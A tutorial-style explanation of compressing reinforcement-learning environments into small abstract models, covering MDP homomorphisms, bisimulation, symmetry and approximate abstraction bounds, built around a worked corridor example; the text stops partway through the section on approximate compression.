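# Compressing a reinforcement-learning environment into a small abstract model: MDP homomorphisms, learned abstractions and transfer

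## States, actions and what it means to compress an environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial which actions earn it reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a maze, a video game or a street with traffic, which usually contains much more detail than good decisions require. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which needs to know the positions and speeds of other vehicles but not the colour of the buildings. Compressing an environment means replacing its many states with a few abstract ones and learning how each action leads from one abstract state to another. The agent can then plan in the small model and act in the real environment, though whether this works depends on which details the compression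 removed.

### A corridor with a lamp

The standard formal description of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking a in s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

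For example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered −2 to 2. It has two actions, left and right, and stays where it is if it walks into the wall at either end. It receives a reward of 1 for each step that it begins in cell −2 or cell 2, and 0 for every other step. A lamp switches between on and off with probability 0.1 at each step, whatever the agent does. A state consists of the agent's cell and whether the lamp is on, so the MDP has ten states.

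A policy is a rule for choosing actions: for each state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. The return is the total reward from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 0.9 in the corridor. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains it as an assumption that the interaction will end at the next step with probability 1 − γ, or one in ten for the corridor. An agent that keeps walking into the wall in cell 2 receives a reward of 1 at every step, so its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

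The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state. The Q-value of a state and an action is the expected return if the agent takes that action in that state and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. For the corridor, the optimal values are easy to work out by hand and are the same whether the lamp is on or off.

| Cell | Q-value of left | Q-value of right | Value |
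|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 10 | 9.1 | 10 |
| −1 | 9 | 7.29 | 9 |
| 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 7.29 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 9.1 | 10 | 10 |

The best action in each state is the one with the higher Q-value, so the best policy is to go to the nearer end and stay there. In cell 0 the two actions have equal Q-values.

A computer can find these numbers by value iteration. It starts with a guess for the value of every state, say zero, and then sweeps through the states again and again, replacing each value with

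Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Vₖ(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all next states s′. After one sweep the end cells have value 1 and the others 0. After two, the end cells have 1.9 and their neighbours 0.9, and cell 0 rises above zero only on the third. Each sweep shrinks the largest error by a factor of at least γ. In the corridor the largest error starts at 10, and 44 sweeps bring it below 0.1.

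Value iteration needs T and R, which together form a model of the environment. Computing a policy from such a model is called planning. An agent without a model can still learn by trying actions and adjusting its Q-value estimates based on the rewards that follow. Such methods are called model-free. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns a model from experience and then plans with it.

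Murphy notes that the computation needed for exact planning often grows polynomially with the number of states and actions, which becomes unmanageable when a state combines several variables, because the number of combinations multiplies. With twenty lamps instead of one, the corridor would have 5 × 2²⁰ states, a little over five million, even though the agent's problem would be just as easy as before.

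### The commuting condition

A compressed model has two parts. The encoder, φ, maps each state s to an abstract state φ(s). The abstract transition model, F, takes an abstract state and an action and predicts the next abstract state. In the corridor, an obvious encoder keeps the cell and discards the lamp.

There are now two ways to find out which abstract state the agent will be in after its next action. One is to take the action in the real environment and encode the result. The other is to encode the present state and apply the abstract transition model. The commuting condition is that both give the same answer. If the environment is deterministic, so that T(s, a) is simply the next state, the condition reads

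φ(T(s, a)) = F(φ(s), a) for every state s and action a.

*Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (van der Pol, Kipf and colleagues, 2020) calls this property equivariance under actions. The word "commuting" comes from the square diagrams that mathematicians draw for it, with the real states along one side and the abstract states along the other. Both routes from one corner to the opposite corner give the same result.

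When chance plays a part, the two routes have to agree on probabilities. The real environment gives a probability for each next state, the abstract model needs one for each next abstract state, and a single abstract state may stand for a whole group of real ones. So the probabilities within each group add up:

F(z′ | φ(s), a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a), with the sum over all s′ for which φ(s′) = z′.

Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, derive this form from a general definition of maps that preserve a system's dynamics. The left side depends on s only through φ(s), so any two states in the same group must have the same probability of reaching each group, for each action. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, informally describe a good grouping this way. The condition does not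 restrict where inside a group the agent lands.

Planning also requires rewards, so a second equation usually requires the abstract model's reward for φ(s) and a to equal R(s, a). Without it, a model that maps every state to one abstract state would satisfy the first equation, because it always predicts the next abstract state correctly. Van der Pol and colleagues also allow the map to relabel actions differently in different states, but the examples here leave action labels unchanged.

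### Dropping the lamp

The encoder that discards the lamp's state maps the ten states to five groups of two, one for each cell. If the agent is in cell 1 with the lamp on and goes right, it lands in cell 2, where the lamp is on with probability 0.9 and off with probability 0.1. Both of these states belong to the group for cell 2, so the probability of reaching that group is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. If the lamp had been off at the start, the two probabilities would be swapped and the sum would still be 1. The same calculation works for every cell and both actions, because the lamp's two outcomes always fall in the same group.

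The rewards match as well, since they depend only on the cell. The five-state model therefore satisfies both equations, and value iteration on it gives the values in the table above. More generally, *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that an exact abstraction of this kind preserves both the values of policies and the optimal values. Besides having fewer states, the small model is deterministic, because all the randomness in the original MDP was in the lamp.

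The lamp is an exogenous variable, a part of the state that changes by itself and that no action affects. It is safe to drop because it also has no effect on the agent's movement or reward. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, define a part x of the state as exogenous if its next value depends only on its present value, but x can still influence the rest of the state and the reward. In one of their examples, a mobile phone network operator cannot control how many customers turn up but should take them into account. If the end cells of the corridor gave a reward of 2 when the lamp was on, the lamp would still be exogenous, but the five-state model would get the rewards wrong.

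### Merging cells 0 and 1

An encoder that mapped the neighbouring cells 0 and 1 to a single abstract state, m, would compress the environment further, but the abstract model could no longer predict every transition correctly. The rewards would still match, since neither cell gives a reward. But going right from cell 0 leads to cell 1, which is still in m, while going right from cell 1 leads to cell 2, which is not. The abstract transition model can have only one outcome for "right from m", so it will be wrong for one of the two cells. Going left fails in the same way.

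The abstract state no longer contains enough information to predict what comes next. An agent that entered m from cell −1 must be in cell 0 and needs two more steps to reach cell 2, while an agent that entered m from cell 2 must be in cell 1 and needs one. The past now helps with the prediction, which the Markov assumption rules out. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives an example with the same fault. From a starting state, action a leads to one state and action b to another. An encoder merges these two states, so the result of the next action depends on which action came before.

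One can still build a model by averaging. Vereecken and colleagues define a family of abstract MDPs for a given encoder, each with its own weights for the states in a group. With equal weights on cells 0 and 1, going right from m leads to m half the time and to cell 2 the other half. Value iteration then gives m a value of about 8.18, but the true values of the two cells are 8.1 and 9, and no choice of weights can match both.

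The best policy in this averaged model is still to go right from m, which happens to be an optimal action in both cells. So the commuting condition is stronger than what an agent needs to choose well in one task. Zhang and colleagues call it a "deliberately strong" notion of abstraction and note that some abstractions preserve only the values or the optimal policy. The stronger property is worth having because it makes the model's predictions correct, and correct predictions remain useful when the task changes.

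### Fewer states, fewer dimensions

"Compression" has more than one meaning in this literature, and it is easy to slide between them.

Compressing an environment can mean reducing the number of abstract states, as in the corridor, or reducing the number of dimensions, as in most work with neural networks, where the encoder outputs a vector. In one experiment by van der Pol and colleagues, the encoder turns a three-channel, 48-by-48-pixel picture of a room, or 6,912 numbers, into 50 numbers. A space of 50 dimensions still contains infinitely many points, so ordinary value iteration cannot sweep through them. To get a finite model, van der Pol and colleagues sampled 1,024 recorded states, encoded them, removed duplicates and planned over the remaining points. A model can also have few states and many dimensions. The five cells of the corridor could be five points on a line or in a thousand-dimensional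 space, and the abstract MDP would be the same.

The other ambiguity is about the encoder's input. An agent often receives an observation instead of the state itself. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes the state, which is the underlying condition of the world, from the observation, which is what the agent sees of it. Suppose the agent sees the corridor as a picture of 48 by 48 pixels. An encoder that turns the picture into "cell 1, lamp on" makes the observation much smaller but still distinguishes all ten states. An encoder that outputs only "cell 1" also compresses the state, because it drops whether the lamp is on.

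Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, accept the first kind of encoder and reject the second. They call a model faithful only if it satisfies the commuting condition and never gives two different states the same abstract state. The five-state corridor model predicts perfectly but is not faithful in this sense. They require faithfulness because a model that keeps the full state can serve any task defined on that state. If a later task rewards standing in cell 2 while the lamp is on, an agent with the five-state model cannot tell when the reward is due. The objection is fair, but with twenty lamps a faithful model must keep all five million states. Which kind of compression is better depends on whether any later task will involve the lamps.

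### Why want a small model

The most obvious reason to compress an environment is that planning then takes less computation. One sweep of value iteration considers every combination of state, action and possible next state, which makes 200 combinations for the full corridor and 50 for the version without the lamp. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trained an encoder and a transition model on raw images, and found that planning with them was up to 48 times faster than with models built on large pretrained vision networks. The speedup comes mostly from the compact encoding, which represents an image with about 200 times fewer tokens (the units that the network processes) than the slower model used for comparison.

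A small model also needs less data, since every experience in a group of states counts towards the same few estimates. In the corridor, 1,000 recorded steps spread evenly give 50 examples for each state-action pair in the full MDP, and 100 in the five-state model. With twenty lamps, the full MDP would have over ten million pairs, and the agent would never see most of them. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, describe the trade-off when the grouping is only approximately right. A coarser grouping gives more samples per estimate but adds an error that more data cannot remove, so abstraction helps most when data are scarce.

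Van der Pol and colleagues saw this pattern in CartPole, a standard task in which the agent tries to balance a pole on a moving cart for as long as possible. With 100 recorded runs as training data, the best version of their method kept the pole up for about 172 steps on average, compared with 24 for a model-free agent. With full training, the model-free agent did better, at 198 steps to 186.

The last reason is that the model can be reused. The corridor's transitions stay the same if the reward moves from the ends to the middle, so an agent with the five-state model only has to replace the rewards and plan again. A model-free agent has stored Q-values for the old reward and must go back to the environment to learn new ones. Van der Pol and colleagues tested new goals in the room shown in the 48-by-48 pictures, where the agent had to fetch a key and carry it to a corner. Their planning agent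 reached goals that were not part of its training in about 7.5 steps on average. The model-free agent took 67 steps on the new goals, compared with 10 on its training goals, even though it had trained on more than five times as much data.

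## Exact compression: model minimization and MDP homomorphisms

We found the five-state corridor by guessing that the lamp could be dropped because it does nothing, and a short calculation confirmed that dropping it satisfies the commuting condition. Dean and Givan's 1997 work on model minimization provides an algorithm that removes the need to guess. It works out which states can be merged from a complete list of transition probabilities and rewards.

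A partition divides the states into groups so that each state belongs to exactly one. The partition is homogeneous if any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same group satisfy, for every action a and every group B,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)

Σ T(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ T(s′ | s₂, a), with both sums over all s′ in B.

These are the two equations of the previous section, written without an encoder. Each group becomes one abstract state in the small model, with the rewards and summed probabilities that all its members share.

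A homogeneous partition is a bisimulation. The term comes from the theory of concurrent programs, where two programs are bisimilar if each can match every step of the other and go on matching afterwards. In *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Ravindran (2004) defines bisimulation for MDPs as a pairing between the states of two MDPs with the same actions. Paired states must have equal rewards and equal probabilities of reaching corresponding groups of states. If the two MDPs are the same, the pairing produces a homogeneous partition.

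Two environments can give the same rewards for every fixed sequence of actions and still not be equivalent, because an agent following a policy can react to the state it is in. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore reject equal rewards for action sequences as too weak a test of equivalence. Suppose a coin toss puts the agent in one of two rooms. In one room the left door leads to a prize, and in the other the right door does. A second environment has a single room, where either door leads to the prize half the time. Every fixed sequence of actions wins half the time in both environments, but an agent that sees which room it is in can win every time in the first. Bisimulation distinguishes the two environments because it compares states step by step.

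### Splitting groups until they are stable

Dean and Givan's algorithm starts by grouping all states that have the same rewards. It then splits a group whose states differ in their probability of reaching some other group (or of staying in their own), and repeats until no such group remains.

In the corridor, grouping states by reward gives two starting groups. The "end" group contains cells −2 and 2, and the "middle" group contains cells −1, 0 and 1, whether the lamp is on or off. We then calculate the probability that each action takes the agent to the end group.

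| Cell | Starting group | Left reaches the end group | Right reaches the end group |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | end | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | middle | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | middle | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | middle | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | end | 0 | 1 |

The two end cells have different entries, so the end group splits in two. The three middle cells all differ, so the middle group splits in three. There are now five groups, one for each cell, and the check from the previous section shows they are stable.

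The algorithm never separates "lamp on" from "lamp off", even though it isn't told that the lamp is irrelevant. The two lamp states of a cell start in the same group, and the algorithm would split them only if they differed in their rewards or in their probability of reaching some group, which they don't.

The result is also the coarsest homogeneous partition, meaning that no other one merges more states. To see why, take any homogeneous partition P and suppose that each of its groups still lies inside one of the algorithm's current groups, as it does at the start. Each current group is then a union of groups of P. Two states that P keeps together have equal probabilities of reaching every group of P, so they have equal probabilities of reaching every current group, and the algorithm does not separate them. It therefore never separates two states that some homogeneous partition keeps together.

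The drawback is the running time, which Ravindran puts at linear in the number of state-action pairs and quadratic in the number of final groups. This becomes long when there are millions of pairs. Ravindran and Barto warn that the splitting can take as long as solving the original MDP. Most practical variants therefore use the structure of the problem's description. If a state is a list of variables, for example, the search can be limited to encoders that keep some variables and drop the rest. With twenty lamps in the corridor, it is enough to check that no lamp influences the cell or the reward, which doesn't require listing all five million states.

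### Mirror images and the meaning of "left"

The five-state model still contains a redundancy. The corridor is symmetric about cell 0, so cells −1 and 1 are equivalent up to reflection. Each is one step from the nearer end and three from the other, and both have value 9. But the algorithm separates them immediately, because a homogeneous partition compares the same action in both states, and going left from cell −1 reaches the nearer end while going left from cell 1 moves away from it.

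Ravindran and Barto give the example of a five-by-five grid with a goal in the north-east corner. The grid is symmetric about the diagonal through that corner, and going east on one side of the diagonal corresponds to going north on the other. Dean and Givan's method cannot merge any of the 25 cells, but folding the grid along the diagonal reduces them to 15.

To allow such folds, Ravindran and Barto introduced the MDP homomorphism. It consists of a state map f, which is an encoder like φ in the previous section, and an action map g_s for each state s. The action map translates each action available in s into an action available in the abstract state f(s). If F and R̄ are the transition probabilities and rewards of the abstract MDP, the two defining equations are

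F(z′ | f(s), g_s(a)) = Σ T(s′ | s, a), with the sum over all s′ for which f(s′) = z′

R̄(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a)

for every state s, every action a available in s and every abstract state z′. The maps must also be surjective, which means that every abstract state is the image of some real state, and every action available in f(s) is the image of some action available in s. If each g_s leaves its action unchanged, the definition reduces to the commuting condition and the reward equation of the previous section. Ravindran calls this special case a state homomorphism.

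Under this definition, the corridor folds in half. The state map sends each state to its cell's distance from the centre, so f(−1, lamp on) = f(1, lamp off) = 1. To the right of the centre, g_s maps right to "outward" and left to "inward", and to the left of the centre it does the reverse. In cell 0, both actions lead away from the centre, so both map to "outward" and the abstract state 0 has only one action.

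The folded model has three states and five state-action pairs, compared with ten states and twenty pairs in the original. Moving outward takes the agent from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2. In state 2, moving outward hits the wall and leaves the agent in 2. Moving inward takes it from 2 to 1 and from 1 to 0. Each step that begins in state 2 earns a reward of 1. Solving this model gives the following values.

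| Distance from centre | Q-value of inward | Q-value of outward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 7.29 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 9.1 | 10 | 10 |

Every number in the table for the original corridor appears here under the corresponding abstract state and action. For example, right in cell −1 and left in cell 1 both had a Q-value of 7.29, and they are now the single action "inward from distance 1", with the same Q-value. One sweep of value iteration now considers 15 combinations of state, action and next state, down from 50 in the five-state model.

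The fold works because the reward is the same at both ends. It would not transfer to a later task with a reward at only one end.

### Why the values agree

The agreement is no accident of the corridor. Ravindran and Barto prove that for any MDP homomorphism, the optimal Q-values satisfy

Q*(s, a) = Q*(f(s), g_s(a)),

where the left side belongs to the original MDP and the right side to the abstract one. The proof runs value iteration on both MDPs in parallel and shows by induction that they agree after every sweep.

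Let V_k be the values in the original MDP after k sweeps and V̄_k the values in the abstract MDP. Both start at zero, so V₀(s) = V̄₀(f(s)) for every state. Now suppose that V_k(s) = V̄_k(f(s)) for every state. The next sweep in the original MDP computes

Q_{k+1}(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V_k(s′), with the sum over all states s′.

By assumption, V_k(s′) depends only on the abstract state f(s′). All next states with the same abstract state z′ therefore contribute the same value, and one can add up their probabilities first:

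Q_{k+1}(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ [ Σ T(s′ | s, a) ] V̄_k(z′),

where the outer sum runs over the abstract states z′ and the inner sum over the states s′ with f(s′) = z′. The inner sum is the right side of the first defining equation, and R(s, a) is the right side of the second. Substituting both gives

Q_{k+1}(s, a) = R̄(f(s), g_s(a)) + γ Σ F(z′ | f(s), g_s(a)) V̄_k(z′) = Q̄_{k+1}(f(s), g_s(a)).

The values agree too. The value of s is the highest Q-value among the actions available in s, and the value of f(s) is the highest among the actions available in f(s). Since g_s is surjective, both maxima are taken over the same set of Q-values, so they are equal. Hence V_{k+1}(s) = V̄_{k+1}(f(s)), which completes the induction. Value iteration converges to the optimal values, so the optimal values agree as well.

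The last step shows why the maps must be surjective. If the folded corridor had an extra action, "jump to the end", that matched no real action, every real action would still match its abstract counterpart. But the abstract values would be too high, and the best abstract policy would use an action the agent cannot carry out.

### Lifting a policy

Planning in the folded model produces a policy such as "always go outward", which the agent cannot execute directly because its controls are left and right. Turning an abstract policy into one for the original MDP is called lifting. If π̄ is the abstract policy, the lifted policy π chooses action a in state s with probability

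π(a | s) = π̄(g_s(a) | f(s)) / n,

where n is the number of actions in s that g_s translates into the same abstract action as a.

In cells 1 and 2, only right translates into outward, so n = 1 and the lifted policy goes right with probability 1. In cells −1 and −2, it goes left. In cell 0, both actions translate into outward, so n = 2 and the agent chooses each with probability one half. Ravindran notes that the even split is only a convention that makes the lifted policy unique. Any split whose probabilities add up to that of the abstract action gives the same return, including always going right in cell 0.

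An optimal abstract policy always lifts to an optimal policy in the real MDP. The abstract policy gives positive probability only to abstract actions with the highest Q-value in their state. By the theorem, the real actions that map to them also have the highest Q-value in the real state.

The action maps are needed to determine which action to take in each original state, because equal values alone are not enough. If a grouping merged two states only because they had the same value, and the small model did not specify which action achieves that value in each, one could compute the merged state's value correctly and still not know what to do there.

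### Finding the fold automatically

So far we have found the fold by looking at the corridor, as we first found the encoder that drops the lamp. Ravindran's dissertation extends the splitting algorithm to find the fold. The extended algorithm groups state-action pairs instead of states. Two states then belong together if their state-action pairs fall into the same set of groups, even if the actions have different names.

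Leaving out the lamp, the corridor has ten pairs. The four pairs in the end cells earn a reward and the other six do not, which gives two starting groups. The algorithm then splits them by where they lead:

- Left from −2 and right from 2 stay at an end, while the other two end pairs lead to the middle.
- Left from −1 and right from 1 lead to an end, while the remaining four middle pairs stay in the middle.

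Cells −1 and 1 now each have one action that leads to an end and one that does not, so they belong together. Neither action in cell 0 leads to an end, so cell 0 is on its own. The four pairs that stay in the middle must then be split, because the two in cell 0 lead to the group of cells −1 and 1, while right from −1 and left from 1 lead to cell 0. No further splits are needed, and the resulting five groups of pairs and three groups of states are the pairs and states of the folded model.

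Ravindran proves that the coarsest stable partition of this kind gives a minimal model, one that no further homomorphism can shrink. Like Dean and Givan's version, the algorithm needs the whole MDP as input.

### Symmetry as a special case

People often know the symmetries of a problem before they know its transition probabilities. An engineer can see that a robot's left and right arms are mirror images without measuring how either one moves. People can therefore use symmetries to find homomorphisms without running the splitting algorithm.

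A symmetry of an MDP is a relabelling of its states and actions that leaves all transition probabilities and rewards unchanged. Formally, it is a homomorphism from the MDP to itself that merges no states or actions. The corridor has four symmetries: leaving it as it is, mirroring it (which also swaps the actions left and right), swapping "lamp on" with "lamp off", and combining the mirroring with the lamp swap. The lamp swap is a symmetry because the lamp is as likely to turn on as to turn off.

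The symmetries of an MDP form a mathematical group, so any two can be combined and each can be undone. The orbit of a state-action pair is the set of pairs that the symmetries can map it to. Ravindran and Barto prove that merging each orbit into one abstract pair always gives a homomorphism. If a symmetry maps (s₁, a₁) to (s₂, a₂), it also maps each next state of the first pair to an equally likely next state of the second. Since the symmetry moves states only within their orbits, both pairs have the same probability of reaching each orbit of states. In the corridor, every orbit contains four of the twenty pairs, so this construction gives the five pairs of the folded model.

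Not every homomorphism comes from a symmetry. Suppose the lamp turned on with probability 0.1 but off with probability 0.3. Swapping "on" and "off" would change the MDP, so the mirror would be the only symmetry left, and merging its orbits would leave six states. Dropping the lamp would still be a valid homomorphism and would give the same three-state model as before.

Delayed feedback is a more practical example. In *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, Lee, Kim and Han (2026) study agents that observe each state only after a fixed number of steps. The standard solution is to treat the last observed state and all actions taken since as a new state. In the corridor without the lamp, a delay of three steps turns 5 states into 5 × 2³ = 40. But an agent that last saw itself in cell 0 and then went right, right and left is now in cell 1, and so is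 an agent that last saw itself in cell 2 and then went left, left and right. Lee and colleagues merge all such histories that lead to the same present state. They prove that when the dynamics are deterministic, this is an exact homomorphism and leaves no more states than the original, undelayed MDP. When the dynamics involve chance, two histories rarely give exactly the same probabilities for the present state, so the merging becomes approximate.

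### How much data symmetry saves

A smaller model needs less data, and for symmetries one can estimate how much less. Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that acts in episodes of H steps. They count the episodes in which its policy falls short of the best possible return by more than ε. An existing result for learning without symmetry bounds this number, with probability at least 1 − δ, by roughly

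H² · C · |S| · |A| · ln(1/δ) / ε²,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and C is the largest number of next states that can follow a single state-action pair. Since an optimal policy for the folded MDP lifts to an optimal one for the original, the agent can learn in the folded MDP, and the bound then applies with the smaller numbers. For a ring of N positions that looks the same after any rotation, folding divides the number of states by N and leaves |A| and C unchanged. The bound therefore falls by a factor of N.

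The more general theorem of Mazouz and colleagues divides the bound by the product of the orbit sizes of the states, the actions and the next states. For the corridor, this overstates the reduction. Without the lamp, the mirror pairs up cells and pairs left with right, so the formula divides by two for the states and by two again for the actions. But folding only reduces the ten state-action pairs to five, a factor of two. The number of states falls only from five to three, because cell 0 is its own mirror image, and the folded model still needs two actions away from the centre. Counting the state-action pairs that remain after folding is safer than multiplying orbit sizes.

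Mazouz and colleagues trained agents on rings of different sizes, with and without the symmetry built in, and measured how many steps the agents took to converge. The results support the claim that symmetry helps, but not the predicted factor of N.

| Positions on the ring | Steps without symmetry | Steps with symmetry | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 281 | 290 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1,444 | 617 | 2.3 |
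| 35 | 6,207 | 1,351 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 177,334 | 2,157 | 82 |

Up to 35 positions, the saving is much smaller than N. At 40 it jumps above N, which looks more like the ordinary agent failing than like a steady scaling law. There was little reason to expect the saving to match the bound closely, because the bound describes the worst case for a learner that keeps a separate estimate for each state-action pair.

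The same work tested Rubik's cubes of increasing size. An ordinary agent solved the 2 × 2 cube every time but the 5 × 5 cube only 43% of the time. Replacing symmetric positions with one standard representative before the agent saw them, which amounts to applying the state map f by hand, raised the success rate on the 5 × 5 cube to 84%. Building the symmetry into the network's architecture, a more complex method, gave 81%.

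### Separating the action translation from the state map

An MDP homomorphism merges states and renames actions at the same time. Zhang and colleagues separate these two operations using coalgebras. A coalgebra is a set of states together with a function that gives each state's one-step behaviour. For a reinforcement-learning environment, this behaviour is what the agent observes in the state and, for each action, the probabilities of the next states. A homomorphism between two coalgebras must leave the available actions and the observations unchanged, so it can only merge states. Renaming actions is a separate operation that changes the agent's controls and does not merge states.

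We can split the fold of the corridor into three steps in this way. First, we replace the controls "left" and "right" with "inward" and "outward". The environment still has all ten states, and a small adapter reads the agent's cell and converts "outward" into right on one side and left on the other. In cell 0 it can convert "outward" into right and "inward" into left. Next, we reduce the observation to the reward alone. The adapter needed the cell as input, but a homomorphism that preserves the cell as an observation cannot merge different cells. Finally, the state map sends each state to its distance from the centre, and this map is now an ordinary coalgebra homomorphism. The result differs from the earlier folded model only in that state 0 keeps two actions, which do the same thing.

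With the renamed actions, Dean and Givan's original algorithm also finds the three-state model. As before, it starts by grouping the cells into the ends and the middle. Moving outward leads to an end from cells −1 and 1 but not from cell 0, so the algorithm splits off cell 0, and the groups are then stable. The advantage of MDP homomorphisms over homogeneous partitions therefore comes entirely from the choice of action names. The designer of the agent's controls often makes that choice. A robot with the commands "towards the wall" and "away from the wall" can benefit from the corridor's symmetry without state-dependent action maps.

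Ravindran's dissertation proves that, if action names stay fixed, a bisimulation between two MDPs exists exactly when some third MDP is a homomorphic image of both. In that case, bisimulations and homomorphisms allow the same reductions. Ravindran adds that defining bisimulation on state-action pairs instead of states could cover the more general case, where action names can change.

The coalgebra account also makes the theory easier to reuse. The induction above covers only optimal Q-values, and researchers who wanted a similar result for another property have usually written a new proof along the same lines. Zhang and colleagues prove general theorems for properties defined through one-step behaviour, including value functions, bisimulations and safety conditions such as "the agent never enters a forbidden state".

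### Useful abstractions that are not homomorphisms

A homomorphism guarantees that planning in the small model gives an optimal policy, but a small model can also give one without a homomorphism. For example, the averaged model that merged cells 0 and 1 had the wrong values but still led to optimal actions. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) shows that a model can even break the commuting condition and still get the values that matter exactly right.

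They require the abstract model to match how the agent passes through a group as a whole, rather than every step. An abstract action stands for an option, which is a policy that the agent follows until it leaves the current group. For each abstract action, there must be an option that achieves what the abstract model predicts from every state where the agent can enter the group. The model predicts the reward that the agent collects inside the group and the probability of moving to each neighbouring group, with later arrivals discounted by γ per step. The model must also be optimistic, meaning that no option can do better than it predicts. If both requirements hold exactly, an optimal abstract policy translates into an optimal policy for the real environment.

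Cipollone and colleagues prove that every MDP homomorphism meets these requirements. Their counterexample to the converse is an MDP with three states in a row and a single action. The action moves the agent from the first state to the second and from the second to the third, where it then stays. Only the third state gives a reward. This is the right half of the corridor for an agent that can only go right, so the states keep the names cell 0, cell 1 and cell 2.

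Suppose that the agent starts in cell 0, and merge cells 0 and 1 into a group m. As before, this merger violates the commuting condition, so it is not a homomorphism. But the agent always enters m at cell 0, so it always takes exactly two steps to reach cell 2, and the discounted probability of getting there is γ². An abstract model that leaves m with probability p at each step gives a discounted probability of

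γp + γ²(1 − p)p + γ³(1 − p)²p + … = γp / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

Setting this equal to γ² and solving for p gives p = γ/(1 + γ), or about 0.47 for γ = 0.9. The value of m is then 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, which equals the value of cell 0. The model has no separate value for cell 1, but the agent never enters the group through that cell.

In the full corridor the agent can enter m from either side, so the model must include where the agent came from. Cipollone and colleagues handle such cases by letting the abstract transitions depend on the previous abstract state as well as the current one. This fails only if the agent can enter a group from the same neighbour at places with very different consequences.

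Their paper also states that homomorphisms and bisimulations are equally expressive, citing Ravindran's theorem about common images. That theorem covers only homomorphisms that leave action names unchanged. With the controls "left" and "right", bisimulation reduces the corridor to five states, while a homomorphism that renames actions reduces it to three. The counterexample still holds because it has only one action, so renaming doesn't matter.

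A model that meets only the weaker condition can get the timing of transitions wrong. The model with p = 0.47 predicts that the agent will leave m after one step almost half the time, though the agent never does, and that it will sometimes stay for five steps or more. The model's predictions are right only after discounting, and only for one discount factor. With γ = 0.5, p would have to be one third. A homomorphism's transition probabilities do not depend on γ, so one can change the discount factor and plan again with the same model.

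In return, a realizable abstraction can compress time as well as states. If the agent spends many steps inside each group, the abstract model can treat each stay as a single step and use a smaller discount factor, which shortens the planning problem. Cipollone and colleagues prove that compressing time requires long stays in every group and sparse rewards. The corridor's rewards are not sparse, since an agent at either end collects a reward of 1 at every step, so the abstract model must keep the original discount factor of 0.9.

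## Approximate compression: how small errors in the model become errors in value

An agent usually has to estimate transition probabilities from data, and exact matching rarely works on estimates. Suppose the corridor's floor is slippery, so that each move fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the agent where it is. The lamp still makes no difference, so the ten states still compress to five. But if the agent tries to move right from cell 1, 100 times with the lamp on and 100 times with it off, it might succeed 91 times with it on and 88 times with it off. The two estimates match exactly only about 9% of the time. With 10,000 tries each, they match only about 1% of the time, because they have more possible values. The splitting algorithm merges the lamp states only if eight such pairs all match, and with 100 tries each, the chance of that is below one in a hundred million.

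Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004, *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*) object to exact bisimulation for this reason, and Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008, *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*) call homomorphisms "brittle" for the same reason. Even perfect estimates would not always help, because in many environments no two situations are exactly alike (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016, *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*). So in practice an agent has to merge states that are only nearly equivalent, and we need to know how much reward it can lose by doing so.

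### From model error to value error

Two numbers measure how far an abstract model is from satisfying the equations for an exact compression. The reward error e_R is the largest difference between R(s, a) and the abstract reward R̄(φ(s), a). The transition error e_P is the largest value, over all states and actions, of

Σ | P(z′ | s, a) − F(z′ | φ(s), a) |, with the sum over all abstract states z′,

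where P(z′ | s, a) is the real probability of landing in the group z′. This sum of absolute differences is the L1 distance between the two distributions.

Now take any abstract policy, follow its lifted version in the real environment, and let D be the largest difference between a state's real value and the value of its abstract state. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max, so no value exceeds R_max/(1 − γ). The difference at any state has three sources:

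- The abstract reward for the current step is wrong by at most e_R.
- The abstract model puts some probability on the wrong groups. Whatever one group gains another loses, so the misplaced probability is at most e_P/2. Each unit of it changes the value by at most R_max/(1 − γ), one step from now.
- The values of the next states are themselves wrong by at most D, also one step from now.

Adding these up gives

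D ≤ e_R + γ e_P R_max / (2(1 − γ)) + γD,

and solving for D gives the value bound

D ≤ e_R / (1 − γ) + γ e_P R_max / (2(1 − γ)²).

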